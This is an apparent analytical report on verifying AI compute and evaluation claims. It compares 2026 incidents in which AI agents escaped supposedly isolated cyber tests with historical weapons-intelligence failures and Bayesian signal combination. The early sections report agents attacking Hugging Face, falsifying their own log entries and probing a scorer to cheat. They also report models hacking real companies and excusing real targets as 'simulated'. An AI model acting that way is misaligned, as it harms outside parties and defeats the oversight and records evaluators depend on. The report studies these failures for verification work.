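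According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that the scan selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first review, but the scan would have missed an incident without the expected signs, and the second stage relied on one Claude model to judge the records of others.

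Google had the same problem in a test of its Gemini model in May 2026. Irregular ran this test too, and everybody again assumed the model would stay inside a simulated network. The model's task was to get information from a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. It reached the systems of three real companies. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that, according to Google, the model stopped each time after recognising that the services were real.

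It is less clear how and when Google learned of the problem. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, which would mean a delay of two to three months. The public found out in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported the case and Google confirmed it. Google had seen no need to announce it, because the companies had suffered no harm and it did not regard the model's behaviour as misaligned.

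Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in tests by Irregular. Four developers therefore had trouble with the same contractor, at least partly for the same reason. Agreement among their safety tests would have given an evaluator less assurance than agreement among the same number of independent tests.

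### The isolated agents that reached Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review was larger and did not involve a connection left open by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It ran many copies of each model as separate agents, which work through a task using tools such as a command line. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The evaluators assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another.

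*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, investigators linked this activity to the attack on 20 July. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

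There had been earlier signs. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI made the connection. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with prohibited internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to the technical report, responders traced the alert to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

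In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's repair of the affected system also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. The leaders responsible for the response apparently did not know about the old board or did not understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

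For almost two months, different people at OpenAI had pieces of evidence that the agents were not isolated, but the assumption that they were isolated remained in place. Missing sensors therefore explain little of the delay. A verifier who relies on a developer's monitoring would need to know who receives the alarms and what they are supposed to do in response.

### What the logs could settle

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a copy of the message board, which yielded about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They could reconstruct which agents had organised what by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

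In July OpenAI had explained the attack by saying that the models were looking for the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating but expected the scorer to check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

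To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but because most transcripts had small gaps, the dataset contained only a bit more than 90 percent of that activity. With a sample of 100, these estimates can be off by several percentage points. Some agents had also communicated through other channels, and most of those messages are missing from the copy of the board.

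It is harder to say how far the investigators could trust the records they had. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified, so that they showed a different action from the one it took. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted part of a log, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it. (Hashing the logs, as described earlier, would help only against later deletions.)

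The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model overlooked data and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

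OpenAI also decided what the investigators could see. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their report substantially. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published a less accurate account. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

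Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. On 5 November, METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

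### The right system, behaving differently

Even when an evaluator has the right model, a working service and a closed environment, the results can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only in tests would still pass every identity check. One way to look for such behaviour is to change what the model is told about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

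From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The evaluators had deliberately provided internet access but assumed that the model would keep to its task. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In one of these runs, it tried to attack a real open-source software project unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's public report to 4 August.

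Anthropic later replayed that run many times from a point before the attack, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays. When researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Such information had little effect once the attack was under way. The model stopped on its own in 2 percent of the replays, and in 5 percent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

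The fall from 83 to 13 percent suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it treats its targets as real. But the figure comes from one run of one model with its usual safeguards off, and it measures the response to a warning, not how often a model recognises a test by itself. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in only 0 to 13 percent of replays under similar conditions. The model also treated something real as part of a simulation, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries evaluators.

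In AISI's own experiments, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in almost all runs, even when told repeatedly that its targets were real people outside the test. Anthropic's warning worked only before the attack had started, so the timing of the warnings might explain some of the difference between the two findings.

A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of what it believed about its situation. AISI found that Mythos 5 often described real targets as simulated to justify what it was doing. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the same model noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but did not stop in any of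 them. A remark such as "this is a simulation" can therefore be an excuse, so counting such remarks is a poor way to measure how often a model recognises a test.

### Errors that nobody reports

Case reports describe only the errors that somebody found and chose to publish, so they cannot show how often such errors go unnoticed. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many animals live in an area from two separate searches:

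estimated total = found in first search × found in second search ÷ found in both.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its wide search found the same three plus one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain undiscovered. Four is better understood as a minimum, because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. The same company did both, relied on AI agents both times, and already knew about all four incidents when it began the second. An incident that is hard to find in one search is probably hard to find in the other too.

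Whether the public learns of an error also depends on luck and on the developer's judgement. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, and Anthropic reviewed its old tests because of what OpenAI had published. Google says it would not have spoken publicly without the newspaper report. The delays in the table may be shorter than is typical, since errors that last longer are more likely to be still undiscovered.

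| Case | What evaluators or users assumed | What was true | What revealed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | LMArena had ranked the released model | It had ranked a variant tuned for chat | Wording of Meta's announcement, style of the answers | About a day |
| Claude, August 2025 | Customers got the model as tested | Three bugs degraded some answers | Complaints from users | About a month from the first bug to its fix |
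| Claude cyber tests, January to July 2026 | The environment had no internet access | It was connected | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months; seven for the fourth incident |
| Gemini cyber test, May 2026 | The model would stay inside a simulated network | It could reach the internet | Unclear; the testing firm informed developers in late July | Probably two to three months |
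| OpenAI cyber test, July 2026 | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | They did both | An internal alert and credentials that matched Hugging Face's | 69 days from the first message |
| Mythos 5 at AISI, July 2026 | The model would keep to its task on a simulated network | It also acted against real targets | AISI's report; later replays tested the effect of warnings | About a week until AISI's report |

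## How remote intelligence misjudged weapons sites

Weapons intelligence is the longest record of the kind of inference that a verifier of data centres has to make. All the AI incidents described above date from the last two years, whereas states have spent decades trying to work out what happens inside closed weapons sites from satellite images, intercepted messages, purchase records and informants. In several cases they later learned the truth, because inspectors got in or because a war ended and the scientists talked.

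The fullest official inquiry was by the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by the president. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) explains why American agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Such inquiries can show how inferences fail, but they can't establish how often this happens because governments rarely investigate correct estimates.

Libya is a partial exception. According to the WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations*, the agencies accurately assessed what nuclear equipment and material Libya had obtained, helped greatly by having penetrated A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. They were worse at judging what Libya could do with the equipment, and some analysts wrongly treated purchases as evidence of technical ability. Someone who estimates an operator's computing capacity from its chip purchases could make the same mistake if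 half the chips have not been installed.

### Enrichment in Iraq before 1991

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Iraq set up an enrichment programme soon after its war with Iran began in 1980. American analysts were looking for a formal, coordinated weapons programme and had not found one by November 1990, so they estimated that Iraq probably would not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been trying a wide range of enrichment methods. The WMD Commission recounts that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

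Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors were there to verify the nuclear material Iraq had declared, so they went to the buildings that held it and had no routine right to look into the others. Iraq also relied heavily on separating isotopes with large electromagnets, which few people expected. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, then given it up as inefficient. An analyst watching for purchases of modern equipment would have had little reason to notice Iraq's use of it.

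The search was too narrow. Inspectors checked the declared material and analysts looked for the kind of programme they expected, so their findings were not good evidence about undeclared material or other kinds of programme.

Even after Iraq lost the war and inspectors gained much wider access, they took years to learn the full story. Iraq moved documents and equipment between hiding places. Iraq admitted to large enrichment programmes when the IAEA confronted it with evidence in early summer 1991, but did not fully declare its work on centrifuges. It became much more open only after Hussein Kamil, who had directed the concealment, defected in 1995 and inspectors obtained a large number of documents.

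In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium. An AI regulator would repeat the mistake at Tuwaitha if it inspected only the halls that the operator had listed as containing AI chips.

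### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies published a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. Most of the agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

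The main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The agencies learned of it in March 2001 and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

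All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That was weak evidence that Iraq wanted centrifuges, because the tubes might have suited rockets just as well or better. Buying them was evidence for centrifuges only to the extent that Iraq was more likely to buy them if it wanted centrifuges than if it wanted rockets.

Comparing the tubes' two possible uses, in rockets and in centrifuges, would have favoured rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions, wall thickness and alloy as the rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and fourteen other countries had used the same alloy in rockets. The tubes were a poor choice for centrifuges. A centrifuge built with them would have had a quarter to a fifth of the separating capacity of Iraq's own prototype from before 1991. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a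 year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever operated so many.

The assessment was wrong partly because analysts had not done enough basic research. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which supplied the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The centre's judgment nevertheless made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused on the grounds that it had already decided what the tubes were for.

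Analysts also saw the precision Iraq demanded in manufacturing the tubes as a sign of nuclear use. The Iraq Survey Group later found more ordinary explanations. Iraq wanted more accurate rockets, and some of its engineers, afraid of the head of military industry, tightened the specifications to look effective. An outsider could hardly have guessed this. The rocket explanation was not perfect either, since Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories shortly before the war. But that inconsistency was weak support for the nuclear explanation, which fit the evidence worse.

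The Department of Energy was right about the tubes, but it wrongly concluded from other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports about uranium from Africa, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission considered this evidence far too weak, and the reports about uranium in Niger turned out to be based on forged documents.

A regulator will face the same problem with computing hardware. Fast links between chips make a cluster suitable for training, but operators also use them to serve large models. The regulator would have to find out whether the equipment suits training better than the declared purpose, and what honest operators buy for that purpose.

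### Missing evidence as proof of concealment

Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and American analysts called this a cover story. When they found little other evidence of a nuclear programme, they attributed the gap partly to Iraq's skill at hiding things. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Iraq hid a large programme before 1991, and it probably has one now.
2. A country with a hidden programme would deny it and conceal the evidence.
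3. Iraq denies having one, and there is little evidence.
4. Therefore Iraq is hiding it well.

The first two steps were reasonable, but the third cannot support the conclusion, because a country without a programme would also deny having one and leave little evidence.

Some numbers make this clearer. Suppose that analysts start with even odds that a programme exists, and that a search would find evidence of a real programme 40 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the odds change to

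(1 − 0.4) : 1 = 0.6 : 1,

so the probability of a programme falls from 50 to about 38 percent. If the country hides things so well that a search would succeed only 5 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 49 percent. With perfect concealment it stays at 50. Skilful concealment makes an empty search less reassuring, but it can never turn one into evidence of guilt. (The exception would be a search so bad that it raised more alarms at innocent sites than at guilty ones.)

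Visible concealment, such as moving documents the night before an inspection, should raise inspectors' estimate of the probability of a violation, but how much depends on how often innocent parties do the same. Saddam Hussein destroyed his stocks of chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War, yet he kept hindering inspectors. He wanted sanctions to end, but he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. The WMD Commission criticised intelligence agencies for never seriously considering that he might have given up the weapons, though it doubted that considering this would have changed their conclusion.

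The earlier miss made this error more likely, because analysts in 2002 worried about being surprised again as they had been in 1991. They adopted what the WMD Commission called "a theory that almost could not be disproved". CIA nuclear analysts told the Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. A useful precaution is to write down before a search what result would count against the suspicion, since a search that cannot produce such a result wastes money.

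An AI regulator could make nearly the same error. American policy held that Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons, and an AI treaty could likewise put the burden of proof on the operator. A missing log might then be a violation in itself, but it would be strong evidence of secret training only if operators who train in secret lose logs much more often than others. Refusing inspectors entry is also ambiguous, since an honest company has model weights and customers' data to protect.

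### Tanker trucks and the satellites that watched them

The October 2002 estimate also claimed that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons, much of it added in the past year. Earlier that year, the agencies had assumed 10 to 100 tons. The main evidence for renewed production was images of trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots, including a distinctive tanker, the Samarra type, which Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. At about eleven sites, analysts saw tankers or other suspicious signs, such as unusual security and freshly graded soil.

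From the tankers they inferred that chemical weapons were present. The number of shipments then suggested that the army had already received such weapons, which in turn suggested that Iraq must have made new ones within the year. The WMD Commission called this layering, because each judgement rested on the one before while its uncertainty got lost on the way. If each of these three steps had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the previous one was, the whole chain would hold with a probability of only

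0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

The Iraq Survey Group closely inspected the two sites with the strongest signs of chemical weapons and found none at either. Analysts who re-examined the images of one site, the Al Musayyib barracks, concluded that they showed ordinary maintenance and logistics. The WMD Commission thought the original analysts should have considered whether the tankers were there to supply water or fight fires.

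Other reports had seemed to support the images, but they were not independent evidence. A senior analyst said he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They then received reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories, almost all from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. The chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other too, so his false story raised confidence in the chemical programme as well as the biological one.

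Another possible cause of the apparent increase in truck traffic was an increase in satellite photography, and this is probably the most useful lesson for anyone who monitors data centres. Analysts began to see more shipments in March 2002, the same month that American satellites began to take many more pictures of suspected weapons sites and of Baghdad. Coverage of Iraq's weapons programmes more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and it now included ammunition depots, such as Al Musayyib, that the satellites had not regularly photographed before. Many of the analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed.

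Suppose a tanker is at a depot one day in ten. A satellite that photographs the depot 20 times in a year will capture the tanker about twice. If the satellite takes 100 pictures the next year, it will capture the tanker about ten times, and an analyst who counts only sightings will report five times as much activity. Dividing sightings by pictures gives about 10 percent in both years. Analysts can't make this correction without earlier pictures, because they don't know how often the tanker was normally there.

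The WMD Commission could not establish how much of the increase in observed activity came from the extra satellite pictures, but it faulted the analysts for not separating sites that had been photographed regularly from those that had not. The same collection bias would affect almost any monitoring of computing. If a regulator doubles the number of power probes, it should expect about twice as many false alarms. A rising count of data centres in one country might only reflect where Epoch AI's analysts had been looking. Verifiers should therefore record how often they looked with the same care as they record what they found.

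### India's surprise tests in 1998

On 11 May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons underground in the Rajasthan desert. Tenet (1998), in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, conceded that American intelligence had not predicted the tests, although it had followed India's nuclear programme for years. Its satellites were capable of detecting test preparations, but the first clear signs appeared in images the night before, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert.

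After the CIA failed to detect India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests, it asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why. His team confirmed that the preparations had been hard to identify because both collecting the intelligence and analysing it were difficult, according to DNA's *CIA failed to detect Indian nuke tests in 1998*, a newspaper report on George Tenet's memoirs. Jeremiah also criticised intelligence analysts and policymakers for assuming that India's new government would behave as the American government would have in its place.

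This error is usually called mirror-imaging. In the critical commentary *India, the CIA & the Bomb*, Parry (1998) notes that the governing party had openly declared its intention to make India a nuclear power. Taking this declaration at face value would not have revealed the test date, but it might have persuaded someone to watch the test site more closely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* blames policy officials throughout the government as well as the intelligence agencies.

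The day after India's nuclear tests, the CIA (1998) said that India had gone to some lengths to conceal its activities and intentions. In DNA's *CIA failed to warn of Indian N-tests and how*, Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, blames Washington for paying too little attention but also credits Indian secrecy for the surprise.

The Americans may have contributed to that success. In 1995 they detected preparations for a test and confronted India with the evidence, which probably helped prevent the test but also gave India some idea of what satellites could see. A verifier faces the same trade-off when it accuses an operator. If it explains that it identified a data centre by its turning fans, the operator can leave the fans running at all its sites.

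Mirror-imaging matters for computing whenever a verifier assumes that cheating would be too expensive. The most effective disguises in the power experiments by Kimpson and colleagues would make a training run take about two to four times as long. A company that mainly wanted to save money would be unlikely to accept that delay, but a government that believed it was in a race might.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

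In mid-August 1998, press reports revealed that American intelligence had found a large underground site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni) in North Korea, according to the chronology in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had promised not to build new reactors of the kind that can produce plutonium for bombs. Such a reactor at the site would have put that agreement at risk.

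The suspicion rested mostly on what was visible above ground. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* mentions huge amounts of excavated soil, which suggested a cavity big enough for a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. Dams and a pipeline looked like parts of a cooling system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* adds South Korean reports of a high-voltage fence and a large military guard. One South Korean politician claimed the site would eventually produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

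North Korea said that it stored food at the suspected nuclear site. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that talks in November 1998 produced no acceptable offer of access. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. It dropped the demand in March 1999 and later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the American government insisted this aid was purely humanitarian.

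Fourteen Americans spent three days at the North Korean site in May 1999. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, following their own plan and crossing the tunnels several times. According to the official report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Given its size and layout, the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium.

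Nine months had passed since the suspicion became public, long enough to remove a lot of equipment. The bare rock makes removal unlikely, because it is hard to install heavy machinery and then make the tunnel look unfinished again. An American team returned in May 2000 and found the site unchanged, according to the State Department (2000).

The Americans could not tell from the visit what North Korea had originally intended to build, and they noted that the site could hold a nuclear plant in future if North Korea made substantial changes. But they had answered the urgent question of whether a reactor was there or under construction.

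The analysts had good evidence of a large cavity with a water supply, and they assumed it held the most worrying thing that would fit. Satellite images of data centres can lead to the same error, because a building with cooling for 50,000 chips may contain 10,000 or none. In principle, on-site inspection is the remedy in both cases. The inspectors could see the bare rock as soon as they went in, which no number of further images from above would have shown.

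### Three inspections or seven

Sometimes both sides know in advance that a signal will be ambiguous and have to agree on how to deal with it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers can register an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but seismologists could not always distinguish one from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some ambiguous signals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, recounts that Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

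Neither number came from a seismologist. Daley describes them as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, with the fear that inspectors would spy on one side of the scale. What the numbers were worth depended on how many events looked suspicious. Suppose that one of them is a secret test and the inspectors choose at random:

| Ambiguous events per year | Chance of inspecting the test with three visits | With seven visits |
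|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 50 | 6% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |

Real inspectors would do better than this by visiting the most suspicious places first. But if there are 100 ambiguous events, reducing that number matters much more than whether three or seven inspections are allowed. Better seismology could have reduced it without letting more inspectors into the country.

The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the gap between three and seven inspections was not the only obstacle. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. The error to avoid is setting an inspection quota without considering the number of alarms. At the false-alarm rates compared at the outset, a regulator would have five or six flagged data centres in the best case and about 500 in the worst. Seven visits would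 usually cover every flagged site in the best case, but fewer than 2 percent of them in the worst.

Leaving out whatever is hard to verify also gives states a way around a treaty. If an AI treaty covered only training at large, easily visible sites, a state could move the work to many small ones, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

### What is different about computing

Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can find on a wall or a workbench years later, which is why wiping surfaces for samples became such a useful part of nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month has no comparable residue to distinguish it from one that answered customers' questions. The model's weights and the operator's logs might reveal the training, but the operator can delete both, so a verifier needs to collect evidence while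 the work is running.

Delay also matters more in a data centre than it did at Kumchang-ri, where a visit nine months late was still informative because tunnels change slowly. With 24 hours' notice of an inspection, a data centre operator can replace a training run with another program in minutes, then resume it after the inspector leaves. A single visit can therefore confirm how many chips are in the building, but it is poor evidence of what they were doing the week before. Frequent visits at short notice could still make a months-long training run very inconvenient, because the operator would have to interrupt it each time.

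Large computing facilities are harder to hide than Iraq's enrichment research was. Iraq could hide that research in buildings that looked like any others at Tuwaitha, whereas the regulator's 50,000 chips need a substation and large cooling equipment for as long as they run. Daley also cites the visibility of data centres and their power sources as one reason monitoring AI training is feasible. The verifier's advantage shrinks quickly below about 10 MW, where a search becomes more like the one that failed in Iraq before 1991.

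## Combining several imperfect signals

No method described so far can determine on its own whether the operator's 50,000 chips run only inference. Several weak tests can combine into a strong one, but only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

Suppose two tests each miss 20 percent of violations and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant sites. If their errors are independent, both tests miss the same violation only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. The price is more false alarms. A regulator who acts when either test raises an alarm will wrongly suspect 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8 percent of compliant sites. Requiring both alarms has the opposite effect, and a third test allows a compromise:

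| The regulator acts on | Violations missed | Compliant sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm of a single test | 20% | 5% |
| Any alarm from two tests | 4% | 9.8% |
| Two alarms from two tests | 36% | 0.25% |
| At least two alarms from three tests | 10% | 0.7% |

Most of this benefit disappears if the tests share a false assumption. A power meter that looks for the beat of training and a current probe that looks for the optimizer update measure different things, but both assume that the hidden training happens at the declared site. Suppose that in 15 of every 100 violations the operator trains somewhere else. Both tests miss those 15. If each test misses 20 in total, its other 5 misses fall at random among the remaining 85 violations, and the two tests together miss

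15% + 85% × (5/85)² ≈ 15.3%.

A hundred more tests at the same site could not bring that below 15 percent.

### Updating the odds

The odds calculation from the example of 1,000 sites also works for several results in a row. It is Bayes' rule in its likelihood-ratio form:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result at a violating site ÷ chance of this result at a compliant site).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is 80/5 = 16 for an alarm from one of these tests and 20/95 ≈ 0.21 for a pass. If the odds again start at 1 to 199, one alarm raises them to 16 to 199, or a probability of about 1 in 13. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 199, or a probability of 56 percent. If the site passes the second test instead, the odds fall to 3.4 to 199, or a probability of about 1 in 60.

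The ratio for the second alarm has to account for the first. An innocent site may have failed the first test because it runs large batches of inference in step, and another test for rhythms would probably raise an alarm for the same reason. If half of the innocent sites that fail the first test also fail the second, the second ratio is only 80/50 = 1.6, and the probability after two alarms is 11 percent, not 56. American analysts made this kind of mistake with Curveball's story about Iraq.

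### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI combined six estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW based on the quality of the sources, rather than taking the middle of the range, which would have been about 165 MW.

Six estimates are worth a lot if they are independent. Suppose each is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five, as Epoch AI says of its estimates of IT power. The average of six independent estimates would then be within about 15 percent equally often. But if the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative is

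6 ÷ (1 + 5ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5 this is only 1.7, and the margin for the average grows to a factor of about 1.3.

Nobody has published the correlation between the errors in the Abilene estimates, but it is unlikely to be near zero. The cooling-based and chip-based estimates both multiply IT power by an assumed overhead to get the building's total power. If Epoch AI used its default of 1.4 and the true factor was 1.3, both results would be 8 percent too high. Epoch AI also tuned its cooling model on reference values, some of which came from chip counts. Crusoe's report gave both the power capacity and the number of chips, so an error or exaggeration there could affect two estimates.

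Signals from the same site also have a more basic dependence, because engineers size the equipment for the same planned load. Epoch AI looked at the substations and gas turbines as well as the cooling. Although the substations and turbines are physically separate from the cooling, estimates based on all three would still agree if half the chips never arrived.

The six estimates are therefore good evidence of how much power each building was designed to use, but weak evidence of how many chips are running. They do protect against gross errors. For example, a company's own power figure doesn't depend on recognising the equipment, so it would have exposed the mistake about the cooling at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

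### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, planned from the start to be independent of each other. Each layer is a set of methods that should be able to verify a whole agreement, from the accuracy of declarations to the absence of undeclared sites.

| Layer | What it relies on | Readiness in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that keep signed records of their own work | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough |
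| Network taps | Jointly examined devices that copy traffic between chips | The analysis is unsolved, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors and recomputation | Readings such as power, and trusted computers that repeat declared work | Technical problems remain, and the equipment has to be built |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who are willing to report violations | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
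| Interviews | The difficulty of getting many people to tell the same lie | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Already exists, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view, because the chips handle the actual code and data. These features are also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. If existing chips turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

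Taps and sensors avoid some of this, because a verifier can have simple devices made by a supplier it trusts and attach them to existing chips. For precise results it might need one device per chip, or millions in total. Even then it would be inferring the chips' work from outside, and a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and searches for hidden clusters only as supplements, because an operator could evade them even if the verifier did everything right. But evasion can create new risks for the operator. An underwater data centre would be hard to see from space, but few companies have experience building one, and their employees might reveal the project.

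Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems too optimistic for hidden sites. An old chip that nobody has located may lack the necessary security features, and it has no tap, sensor or ownership record. If an operator built a secret site from such chips, for example smuggled ones, all three technical layers could fail at once. Sharing the secret with only a few loyal people would weaken the other three. More layers at the declared site would not fix this weakness.

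### Whistleblowers and interviews

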